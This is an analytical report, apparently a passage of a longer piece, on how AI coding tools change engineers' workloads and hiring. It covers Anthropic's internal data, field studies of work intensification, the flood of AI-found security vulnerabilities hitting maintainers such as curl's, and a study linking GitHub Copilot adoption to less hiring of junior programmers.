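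The survey provides little evidence on whether engineers rested more, because Anthropic didn't ask how many hours people worked. Respondents reported spending slightly less time on most kinds of task and producing considerably more. Anthropic says it can't tell whether the saved time went into more engineering, other work, checking Claude's output, or life outside work. Some people spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they were cleaning up its code or persisting with problems they would once have given up on.

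### Output and hiring at AI companies

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar figure for his company in April. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

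Some of the additional work goes well beyond minor fixes. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it shouldn't be counted as four years of saved labour.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), an October study by Anthropic's economists, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that commits per engineer were 5.1 times as high as in December 2025. It also describes a comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, in which the adopters' code output rose sharply. Colleagues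 deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code, which suggests that the extra code wasn't mostly junk. But engineers didn't adopt agents at random times, so the agents may not explain the whole rise.

A good part of the saved coding time seems to have gone into managing agents. By August, employees' agents were running for six hours for every hour an employee worked. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the share of employees' Claude sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Technical staff who don't manage people spent 16% more time in meetings than a year earlier, although some of the increase comes from the company being much larger.

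Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck, since agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights the study's estimate that reading what an engineer's agents write in a week would take 424 hours at 250 words a minute. Forty hours of reading would cover 9% of that text. Much of it is probably intermediate output that nobody needs to see, but engineers still have to choose what to check.

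Hochstein also notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The company loses very little when an agent waits while its user has lunch, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how much useful work Anthropic is losing for lack of users' attention.

Anthropic has not used these gains to employ fewer people. Its staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* that the number of technical jobs was also still growing. Yet in an April survey, about a third of the company's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Both can be true if the company would otherwise have grown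 even faster.

Junior engineers have done worse, falling from 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. The number of junior hires may well have fallen too, since Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that openings for junior technical roles have plummeted since December 2025. The smaller share alone doesn't show this, because the share would also fall if total hiring grew and junior hiring stayed the same. Managers now put more weight on judgment and the ability to work alone, and less on specific technical knowledge. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes co-founder Jack Clark as saying that the company hires more very experienced people than before "because the returns on intuition are much greater".

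Outside researchers have questioned the study's motives and framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at the time, and a study reporting that its product multiplies output is good publicity. The headcount figures are more reliable because they come from the company's registration filing.

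They are still a poor guide to other employers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times its revenue a year earlier, because of demand for its models rather than lower coding costs. With that much growth, it would have needed many more engineers even if each had become several times as productive. A retailer whose sales grow by 3% a year does not have that reason to hire.

### More work without being asked

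Most engineers work at companies that don't make AI models. The closest look at such a company comes from a field study by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, who published early results in Harvard Business Review in February 2026 as *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*. They studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed people in the office two days a week, followed the company's internal chat, and held more than 40 long interviews with staff in engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company paid for AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them.

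Ranganathan and Ye found that people worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. One engineer said, "You just work the same amount or even more."

Other people had previously done some of the extra work. Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. Workers also did work that might once have justified a new hire. Engineers then had more to do, because they had to coach colleagues through their AI-written code, correct it, and finish their half-done pull requests. They gave much of this help in chat threads or quick conversations at someone's desk.

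Suppose the product manager in the accounting company builds the export button herself one afternoon. It works on her laptop, but the dates come out wrong and there are no tests, so an engineer spends two hours fixing it. The button was at the bottom of the backlog, and without AI nobody would have touched it for another year. The engineer would otherwise have spent those two hours on something near the top. The company has gained a feature, but to the engineer it looks as though AI has given her more to do and left her own list untouched. If nobody recorded the fix as a task, the company's figures will show the engineer finishing less.

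Work also spread into breaks. People sent prompts during lunch, in meetings, or while a file loaded, and some sent a last one before leaving their desks so the AI could work while they were away. Typing a line to a chatbot didn't feel like work, and some realised only later that their breaks no longer refreshed them as much.

Third, people kept several things going at once. An engineer might write code by hand while an AI produced another version, or run several agents in parallel and revive a long-postponed job in the background. This gave people a sense of momentum, but they had to constantly switch attention and check results. In an interview by Counts, Ye says she was most surprised that people described momentum while prompting, yet some felt busier and less able to disconnect when they described their work overall.

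The study is good evidence that saved time can turn into more work, and it shows how. It can't show how common this is, because it covered one company and had no comparison group without AI. A small technology company may attract people who like trying new tools, and a growing one may get busier with or without AI. The researchers also haven't published a count of the extra hours.

Volunteers seem to respond differently. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a 2025 Harvard Business School working paper on open-source developers. With AI, they shifted time towards writing code and away from managing their projects, which includes reviewing other people's contributions and maintaining the list of open issues. Developers in Chen and Stratton's firms instead shifted from coding to review. This may be because companies can assign reviews to their employees, while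 volunteers can largely choose what they do.

### Commits after hours

The most widely quoted figures on working hours come from Multitudes, a New Zealand company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. Over 15 months, it followed more than 500 developers, surveyed engineering leaders and interviewed staff, according to Tech Waka Podcast's *27% More Productive or Just Working Weekends?* (2026). After their companies introduced AI, engineers merged 27.2% more pull requests and made 19.6% more commits outside working hours.

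Commits measure output rather than time, so this increase doesn't establish that developers are working longer hours, although Scientific American presents it as evidence that they are. Suppose an engineer makes 10 commits over a few evenings a month. If AI helps her produce 27% more per hour, she will make 12.7 commits in the same evenings, more than the 12 or so that a 19.6% rise would give her. If commits increase in line with pull requests, the Multitudes figures are consistent with no extra evening work, or even slightly less.

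Commit times can also misrepresent evening work. A prompt sent from the sofa produces no commit that evening if the result is useless or if the engineer commits it the next morning. An agent that finishes at midnight may commit code while its user is asleep. Calendar and login records would be better evidence, though they would also miss such prompts.

Deadlines complicate the comparison further. Multitudes found that junior and mid-level developers used AI more during a high-pressure period before a launch, while senior engineers largely went back to their old ways of working temporarily, according to LeadDev's *How engineering leaders can dictate AI success* (2026). A deadline can therefore raise both AI use and evening work among less experienced developers, which would make it look as though AI had caused the late nights. Multitudes doesn't claim to have proved that AI caused the change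 in hours.

### Why the work expands

Lauren Peate, who runs Multitudes, thinks managers' expectations are an important cause of the longer hours. People her team interviewed described extra pressure to get more done. They are in a good position to know whether they feel pressure, but they may not know where it comes from.

Ranganathan and Ye's study suggests that the extra work doesn't have to start with a manager. Engineers took on more because starting a task had become easy and often enjoyable. Expectations rose later, as everyone got used to faster work. In Counts's interview, Ye describes how extra effort gradually becomes standard performance. For example, an engineer who is enjoying a new tool might finish twelve tasks in the spring instead of her usual ten, and her manager might then plan the summer around twelve. Researchers who interviewed her in April would find her enthusiastic,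 but by August they would find her under pressure to do the same amount of work.

A single survey can't separate these two explanations, but observing the same people for eight months gives some evidence of which came first. At this company, the engineers' own choices seem to have come first. The company didn't require them to use AI, but managers could still have set targets for their output, so managers may have had more influence than the lack of a mandate suggests.

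Requests from the rest of the company can grow as well. The AI Underwriter, a blog by a manager of AI engineers, says his programmers are busier than ever because everyone now wants a prototype or an automated process. He had expected to do more with the same number of people or fewer, but he is hiring. This is one team's experience of the rebound effect, which would keep engineers busy even if none of them looked for extra work.

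Supervising agents may also be tiring in itself. *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Srinivasa Desikan, 2026) reports that Simon Willison, one of the creators of the web framework Django, can run four agents on four different problems but is worn out by around eleven in the morning. Willison (2026) calls the productivity boost exhausting. He chooses his own projects and hours, so a demanding manager or a shrinking team can't explain his exhaustion. An engineer at Anthropic, quoted by Hochstein, gives one reason by comparing agents to small children, who ask for help just as urgently when they want a juice box opened as when they are bleeding.

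This explains tiredness better than it explains long hours. It also affects how much a firm gains from the time AI saves. If an engineer saves five hours a week but has used up her concentration by lunchtime, her employer can't fill those hours with other demanding work. She may spend as long at her desk as before but be no more able to review a colleague's code. However, Willison's account describes only one person's experience, and running four agents at once is an unusually intense way to work.

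Layoffs could produce the same symptoms without AI, since the people who remain share out the work of those who left. Scientific American notes that many companies introduced AI after years of job cuts and told the remaining staff to do more with less. But job cuts can't be the whole explanation, because an employee at Anthropic, which has been growing rapidly, still described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. Anthropic is also racing its rivals to build better models, however, and that would put pressure on its staff even if they wrote all their code by hand.

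Elsewhere, unfilled vacancies may matter more than layoffs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. If two people leave a team of ten and the company doesn't replace them, the other eight each have 25% more to do. A 25% productivity gain would cover that. The team would deliver as much as before, its backlog would stay the same, and its engineers would feel just as busy, but the company would need two fewer of them. A researcher would need each team's headcount, as well as its output and hours, to distinguish this case from one where the tool doesn't work. Multitudes' two headline figures don't include headcount.

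## Security flaws found by AI: a repair queue that grows faster than it is cleared

AI coding tools mostly speed up work that somebody has already decided to do. In software security, AI also creates work by finding flaws in code that engineers finished years ago.

The best-documented example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. It gives selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws an attacker could use. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes what happens to the flaws it finds.

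### From a report to an installed fix

Suppose the accounting program's export button relies on a free open-source library, and someone reports a possible vulnerability in that library. The library's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, have to reproduce the problem, decide whether it is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, and rate its severity. One of them writes a fix, called a patch, and another reviews it. The project then releases a new version with an advisory that lists the affected versions. The advisory usually includes a CVE number, which identifies the vulnerability in a public catalogue.

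The accounting company's engineers must then adopt the new version, check that nothing else has broken, and release their own update. A customer who doesn't install that update still has the flaw.

The table follows Anthropic's findings through these steps, using the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 November.

| Step | Who does it | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect a flaw | Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
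| Check that it is real | Six outside security firms | 6,376 checked, 6,009 confirmed |
| Report it | Anthropic or one of the firms | 5,087 |
| Respond to the report | The project's maintainers | 3,635 |
| Release a fix | The project's maintainers | 629 |
| Install the fix | Everyone who uses the software | Not counted |

"Reported" means only that a maintainer has been sent a report. Anthropic reported 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws directly to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The firms had checked only about a sixth of the suspected flaws, and Anthropic calls this human review the "rate limiting step". Anthropic also hasn't had the capacity to report some confirmed flaws.

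### 217 fixes or 629?

Anthropic's separate public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report lists fewer fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed, another 4,866 reported to maintainers, and 193 still to be reported. Garrity's post, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, while Anthropic's models produced almost 12,000 new findings.

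The figure of 15 is probably far too low, since the dashboard's count of released fixes rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 that VulnCheck recorded in September to 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article from a German AI news site, explains that the 629 includes every finding for which a project has released a fix, while the 217 includes those marked "fixed" in the ledger. The ledger may lag because Anthropic withholds a finding's details until its disclosure period ends. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as KIberblick notes, and Anthropic sells the models.

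The ledger marks 1,654 entries as duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as repeats of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck also misreads these entries, which Garrity takes as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Many of the duplicates had already gone out to maintainers, so some projects probably had to read about the same bug twice.

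Even on the higher count, the queue is growing. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 fixes, according to a post on a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The number without a known fix has since nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic sent an average of about 150 reports a week. Projects released about 24 fixes a week until late August and about 21 a week after that, so the extra reports did not lead to faster repairs.

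At 21 fixes a week, the existing queue would take about four years to clear. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports are only weeks old and maintainers will reject some of them.

### How much of the queue is worth clearing?

Anthropic's findings are a small part of a much larger increase. *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November and that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, 2026).

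The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If that share holds while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from roughly 670 to 1,400. The additional flaws are therefore not all trivial, although attackers have exploited very few of them.

The percentage itself is shaky. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, refuses to divide exploited flaws by recorded ones because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the total for reasons unrelated to security. The answer also depends on who counts the attacks. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had added 217 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities by 10 November, out of some 95,000 recorded this year, according to Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*. That is about 0.2%. (It is a coincidence that Anthropic's ledger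 also lists 217 fixes.)

Engineers can't assume that the other 98.6% of the queue is safe to ignore. Some flaws go unexploited because people fixed them in time, and nobody knows in advance which ones attackers will choose. Waiting to find out is risky because 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

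A company can reduce the work of testing security fixes by prioritizing them. Suppose it faces 1,000 fixes that each take an hour to test, and attackers will exploit 14 of the flaws somewhere in the world. Testing every fix takes about 71 hours per exploited flaw. If the engineers can safely postpone 800 fixes, because the company doesn't use the affected feature or the machine isn't connected to the internet, that falls to about 14 hours. Someone who knows the company's systems well has to decide which fixes can wait, so part of the time saved goes back into engineering work.

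They have some of the information they need. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs that 44% of the flaws exploited this year are in internet-facing equipment and tools for managing computers remotely. Maintainers have less information, because they usually don't know who uses their libraries or what for.

### Microsoft's fourteenfold increase in fixes

Large companies have been able to speed up their repairs. A year ago, Microsoft averaged about 100 security fixes a month. It released 570 in July and 974 in September (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes*), more than 1,400 in October (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*), and 1,093 in November.

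Microsoft credits AI for the number of flaws found, and Krebs presumes that AI also helped write many of the fixes. Microsoft owns the code and pays the people who repair it, which most open-source projects can't do. Anthropic has also been quicker to repair its own software, and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026).

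These figures include only completed repairs, so Microsoft may be finding flaws even faster than it fixes them. It may also be fixing many that would never have caused harm. By mid-October, the company had fixed more than 4,000 flaws, but CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list this year.

Each release also makes work for Microsoft's customers. Their security teams often test updates before installing them, in case they break other software, and Krebs reports that the huge batches are putting these teams under extra strain. Because the fixes come in bundles, fourteen times as many don't need fourteen times as much testing. But if one fix in 500 broke something a company relies on, 100 fixes a month would cause a problem about every five months, and 1,400 would cause nearly three a month. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, faster coding made reviews take longer for the firms'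 own engineers, whereas here much of the added work falls on other companies.

### How curl coped with the flood

curl is an open-source program and library for transferring data, which its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates is installed about thirty billion times in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. A small team maintains it, and paid support contracts let some of them work on it full time.

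At first, the main problem with AI-written reports was that many described flaws that didn't exist. curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports on 31 January 2026, which Stenberg described on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

False reports had almost disappeared by spring, but good ones kept coming. By early summer, curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, according to the daniel.haxx.se blog page that includes *curl summer of bliss*. Stenberg spent almost all his days checking reports, writing patches, working out when each flaw had entered the code, and drafting advisories. He wrote that "the backlog just grows" if the team doesn't handle reports about as fast as they arrive.

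In July, the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month, except from paying customers. They went back to reviewing other people's pull requests and working on parts of the code they had neglected. Security reports had evidently been displacing this work, which a count of fixed flaws doesn't show. The number of open issues and pull requests still rose during the pause because the maintainers also took time off, but it returned to normal afterwards.

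Turning reports away permanently would be dangerous. In September, someone at Anthropic used the company's new scanner for open-source projects to find one of the worst curl flaws discovered in years. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of reports in recent years were below that level of severity. Stenberg accepts that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers have slightly longer to exploit a flaw, but he hopes more people will share the work. The maintainers have also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so they can treat far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs, which don't need an advisory or a CVE number.

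curl still requires a person to approve every pull request before it is merged. The maintainers also use AI reviewers, which often find another problem or two after the humans have finished. Stenberg doesn't consider the AI reviewers good enough to replace human ones.

The flood of security reports has created plenty of engineering work at curl, but apparently few paid jobs. Stenberg has asked companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so that the project can pay more developers. No new customers signed up during the July pause, when only paying customers could count on a response. More engineering work doesn't lead to hiring if the companies that benefit can leave it to volunteers.

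### Better reports, but inflated severity

A November batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's scanner gives a good idea of how much report quality has improved. The maintainers' verdicts are on the blog page that includes daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

- Five were real vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- Thirty-six were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was completely wrong, and its proposed change would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

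VulnCheck questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its checked findings are real, because curl's maintainers had decided that 19 of the reports were not vulnerabilities. The maintainers had published only 34 of the 45 reports when VulnCheck wrote this. Anthropic's figure covers only findings checked by the security firms, and many of the reports that curl rejected still described real bugs. Of all 45 reports, 41 identified something to fix.

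Exaggerated reports still delay other work, because maintainers put suspected vulnerabilities ahead of everything else. In one analysis that KIberblick mentions, Anthropic's models rated 91.5% of the findings as critical or high severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. AI-written reports also tend to be far too long, although they often include a working demonstration of the problem, which used to take a lot of effort to produce.

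### Do AI-written fixes shorten the queue?

Anthropic's scanner sends proposed fixes with its reports (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). In curl's November batch, a few of these patches were almost exactly right. More often, a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. When Stenberg described the batch, the team had dealt with all but eleven of the problems.

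Whether proposed patches save time depends on how many are usable. Suppose writing a fix takes an hour and checking a proposed one takes 15 minutes. If one patch in three is usable, the maintainer saves an average of 20 minutes of writing per report but spends 15 on checking, a net gain of five minutes. If fewer than one in four are usable, checking the patches takes more time than they save.

Even with a perfect patch, the maintainer still has to verify the claim, find out when the flaw appeared and write the advisory. Fixes can also lead to more reports. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces a set of fixes, researchers use AI to check those fixes for omissions and to search the rest of the code for similar mistakes.

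AI-written fixes have so far saved curl's maintainers some of the work on each repair, but AI-written reports have given them many more repairs to make. Better patches or more careful reports could change that balance. KIberblick's own small AI scanner has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and KIberblick says that 80% are already fixed. It attributes the difference from Anthropic's results to checking every finding before a maintainer sees it. This checking moves some of the work from the maintainers to whoever runs the scanner, and the time it takes limits how many flaws KIberblick can report.

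## GitHub Copilot and hiring at 5,414 firms

The curl project had plenty of engineering work but no money to hire more engineers. Large companies have the money, so their hiring shows more directly whether they want fewer engineers once AI helps with coding. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, followed 5,414 such companies before and after January 2023, when GitHub launched Copilot for large organisations. They estimate that firms that adopted Copilot because of a scheduled contract review hired 29% fewer technical workers per quarter, with the drop concentrated among junior programmers.

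Copilot was then an assistant that completed code and answered questions in a chat window. The data end in June 2025, so they provide little evidence about coding agents.

### The firms and the data

All the firms were already customers of GitHub Enterprise, a non-AI service for storing and reviewing code. GitHub's records show when each firm bought its first Copilot licence. Raymond and Dillon combined these records with data from Revelio Labs, which builds employment histories from LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. The combined data cover each month from January 2021 to June 2025.

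The average firm was 47 years old and had 8,284 workers, 823 of them in technical jobs such as software, data or cybersecurity engineering. Together the firms employed 45 million people, including about 38% of the US programming workforce. By mid-2025, 62% of the firms had adopted Copilot.

Revelio adjusts for people who are slow to update their profiles. For the roughly one-fifth of firms that report headcounts in company filings, yearly changes in Revelio's headcounts correlate at 0.58 with changes in the reported ones. The data are good enough for averages over thousands of firms, but they are noisy.

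### Why comparing adopters with other firms misleads

Firms that later adopted Copilot had hired unusually fast in the 2021 boom. Their hiring then fell back more sharply in 2022, before they could buy the tool.

Raymond and Dillon show the result of ignoring this and comparing eventual adopters with other firms before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Technical hiring at the adopters fell by about 10% relative to the others, but their technical headcount rose by almost 7%. Both figures largely reflect the boom, so neither is good evidence that AI destroys or creates jobs. The people hired in 2021 were still on the payroll in 2023, but the hiring spree had ended.

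### A review date as a lottery ticket

Before a large firm adopts software, lawyers must check the contract, security staff must check what happens to the firm's code, and purchasing staff must negotiate the price. GitHub's customers already bring these people together for contract reviews, usually about once a year.

Suppose two similar insurers signed up with GitHub years ago, and one has its next review in February 2023 and the other in November. The first can consider Copilot at a meeting it was going to hold anyway, while the second must arrange a special purchase or wait nine months. They set their schedules before GitHub launched Copilot, so which insurer has the earlier review can be treated as random. If the first insurer's hiring then slows relative to the second's, Copilot is a likely cause.

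The researchers took each firm's next review date from GitHub's sales records for December 2022, a month before the launch. They used a staggered difference-in-differences design to compare firms that had reached their review with firms that had not yet reached theirs.

The reviews can help measure Copilot's effects only if they changed adoption, and they did. A firm was 8.6 percentage points more likely to have Copilot six months after its review, and about 20 points more likely after a year.

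The review dates must also be unrelated to how the firms' hiring would otherwise have changed. Firms with early and late reviews were similar in their hiring rates, industries and share of engineers, but those with early reviews were larger. GitHub's salespeople earn more commission on big contracts, so they had pursued the biggest customers early in the calendar year, and later reviews took place in the same months. Allowing for separate hiring trends by firm size and industry barely changed the main result.

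The one-year estimates have a weakness that is harder to fix. Most firms have a review about every twelve months, so few are still waiting for one a full year after another firm's review. The estimates therefore probably rely on firms with unusually long gaps between reviews, and those firms may differ from the rest.

Finally, a review must affect hiring only through Copilot. This assumption would fail if firms held their GitHub reviews at the same time as they cut their annual hiring budgets. Raymond and Dillon tested this by looking at accountants, whom a general hiring freeze should also affect, and found no fall in accountant hiring. They also ran the analysis as if Copilot had launched a year earlier and found no significant fall in technical hiring after reviews.

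This last test provides limited evidence because it can follow firms for only two quarters before the real launch, and most of the real fall in hiring appeared in the third and fourth quarters. Two quarters after a review, technical hiring was 3.2% lower with the pretend launch and 4.9% lower with the real one. Neither figure is statistically significant, and the gap between them is small. The pattern across jobs is better evidence, since a firm making ordinary budget cuts would have little reason to spare junior staff who don't write much code.

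### From a 7% fall to a 29% fall

Twelve months after a review, monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower than at firms still awaiting one. The 95% interval runs from 14% lower to less than 1% lower. Only the last two of the twelve monthly estimates after a review are statistically significant.

The 7.6% is an average over all the reviewed firms, but the review didn't change whether most of them had Copilot. Some would have bought it anyway, and others still hadn't bought it after the review. If a review affects hiring only through Copilot, the whole fall must come from the firms whose decision it changed, which researchers call "compliers".

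To find the effect on compliers, Raymond and Dillon divided the effect of a review on hiring by its effect on adoption. Their main estimate uses quarterly data, in which a review lowered hiring by 0.073 log points, or about 7%, and raised adoption by 21.5 percentage points after four quarters:

−0.073 / 0.215 = −0.340.

A change of −0.340 log points multiplies hiring by e^−0.340, or 0.71, so the compliers hired 29% fewer people. Starting from about 55 technical hires a quarter, they would fall to 39, while the average reviewed firm would fall only to 51. The same calculation with monthly data gives a fall of 34%.

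Dividing increases the uncertainty as well as the estimated effect. The 95% interval for the 29% fall runs from 61% fewer hires to 9% more, so chance could explain the result. In slides from July, Raymond and Dillon had reported a 36% fall, with an interval from 3% to 65% fewer hires. The later version is therefore weaker evidence that total technical hiring fell.

The calculation also assumes that hiring depends on whether a firm has adopted Copilot, not on how long ago. This is doubtful if firms need months to roll out the tool and learn what it can do.

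Job advertisements give some further support. Four quarters after a review, firms had 14% fewer open technical vacancies, though this estimate is also borderline. They didn't take measurably longer to fill the vacancies they had, which suggests they wanted fewer people rather than had trouble finding them.

### Why headcount barely moved

Raymond and Dillon found no significant change in separations. They estimated a 2.9% rise for technical staff, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 12%.

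If technical workers left at the firms' overall rate of 1.9% a month, the average firm would lose about 16 of them each month. An increase at that 12% limit would mean about two more departures a month, which is more than the 1.35 hires a month that the average firm lost after a review. The estimates point to slower hiring as the main adjustment, but they do not rule out some extra departures.

Total technical headcount was 1.6% lower a year after a review, a difference that could also be due to chance. Hiring could fall much more than headcount because the average firm hired only about 18 technical workers a month, or 2% of its 823 technical staff. Losing 7.6% of those hires for a whole year would leave it 16 people short, or 2% of its technical staff.

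The effect would be larger at the compliers, the firms that reviews pushed into adopting Copilot. A firm that hired 16 fewer people every quarter would be 64 short after a year, or 8% of its technical staff. If that happened at about a fifth of the firms, the average fall across all firms would be about 1.7%, close to the 1.6% in the data. The headcount result is therefore compatible with a meaningful loss of technical jobs at the compliers, relative to what they would otherwise have had. The paper's own comparison makes the loss look smaller because it divides the missing hires by the whole workforce of about 8,000, including non-technical staff.

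### Fewer junior programmers

Raymond and Dillon estimated how much coding each job involved to see which jobs the firms cut back on. They gave an AI model job descriptions from LinkedIn, with the titles removed, and asked it what share of the work was writing, testing, explaining or debugging code. They used only jobs that began between 2018 and 2022. Software engineers scored highest at 47%, followed by application developers at 36%, data engineers at 33% and quality-assurance engineers at 22%. Infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems and design engineers all scored below 20%.

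The fall in hiring was concentrated in jobs that were both junior and heavy on coding. Neither seniority nor the amount of coding alone predicted where hiring fell. Four quarters after a review, junior hiring in the four roles with the most coding was 16% lower relative to junior hiring in the other four. This result is among the study's most statistically secure. Because it compares groups of junior workers, a general drop in hiring beginners can't easily explain it.

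The estimates for firms that adopted Copilot because of a review are much less precise.

| Quarterly hires, four quarters after review | Estimated effect of adopting Copilot | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All technical roles | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% | −22% to +122% |

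The 40% fall for junior software engineers narrowly misses statistical significance. Raymond and Dillon describe hiring of experienced engineers as stable, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall by half. Comparing junior and experienced hires in the same role at the same firm is more reliable, because it cancels out anything that affects both groups equally. After a review, the ratio of junior to experienced hires fell by 15.5% more in the roles with the most coding than in the others.

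At the start, 72% of junior technical hires went into those coding-heavy roles. According to the estimates, adopting Copilot would reduce that share to 52%, making a computer science graduate about as likely to enter a large firm through cybersecurity or infrastructure as through programming. The 52% is only a rough guide because it has no uncertainty interval.

### Higher requirements, and no shift to India

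Firms seem to have become choosier about experienced software engineers. In the third and fourth quarters after a review, new hires had finished their bachelor's degrees an average of 1.3 years earlier than otherwise expected. The share with a master's degree or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. External hires fell by 13%, while internal hires didn't change significantly.

These figures are averages over all reviewed firms, and the experience figure is suspiciously large. If it came entirely from the fifth of firms whose adoption the review changed, their new hires would have had over six extra years of experience, when new hires usually have 8.7 years in total. It is hard to believe that a code-completion tool had such a large effect. Chance may have inflated the estimate, or reviews may affect hiring in some other way. Many LinkedIn profiles also lack a graduation year.

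Copilot could have encouraged firms to hire in India, their main offshore location, by helping engineers there understand unfamiliar code and communicate with headquarters. It could also have discouraged this hiring by replacing the well-defined programming that firms send abroad. Technical hiring after a review fell by about 6% in India and 3% in the firms' home countries. Neither fall is statistically significant, and the estimate for India is consistent with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a third. The study therefore shows no sign of a shift to India, but it could easily have missed one.

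### Scale, productivity and reallocation

AI can change how many people a firm needs in a particular job through three channels. Cheaper coding may lead the firm to take on more software work. Each worker may finish tasks faster. The firm may also move tasks from one kind of worker to another. Raymond and Dillon combine them in a simple identity:

workers needed in a job = total tasks × share of tasks given to that job / tasks each worker completes.

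Suppose a firm has 1,000 software tasks a month. Junior engineers handle 40% of them and finish ten each, so the firm needs 40 juniors. With Copilot, the firm takes on 50 more tasks a month and each junior finishes twelve. Senior engineers also use the tool to do some work they used to delegate, which lowers the juniors' share to 36%. That leaves 378 tasks for juniors, so the firm needs about 32 juniors, a fifth fewer, even though it produces more software.

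If the firm had expanded to 1,334 tasks instead, it would still need 40 juniors. A net fall in hiring therefore suggests that these firms did not add enough software work to use up the time they expected to save. In Bessen's terms, they behaved as if the elasticity of demand for their software were below one, at least in the first year. Expanding takes longer than cutting back because a firm has to choose, plan and fund new projects, whereas it can leave a vacancy unfilled immediately.

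The word "expected" matters because managers hire based on what they think will happen. A manager who believed an exaggerated sales pitch might have stopped hiring before Copilot saved her team any time. If METR's developers could wrongly believe that AI was speeding them up, so could their managers. Hiring would then recover once managers noticed they were short of engineers.

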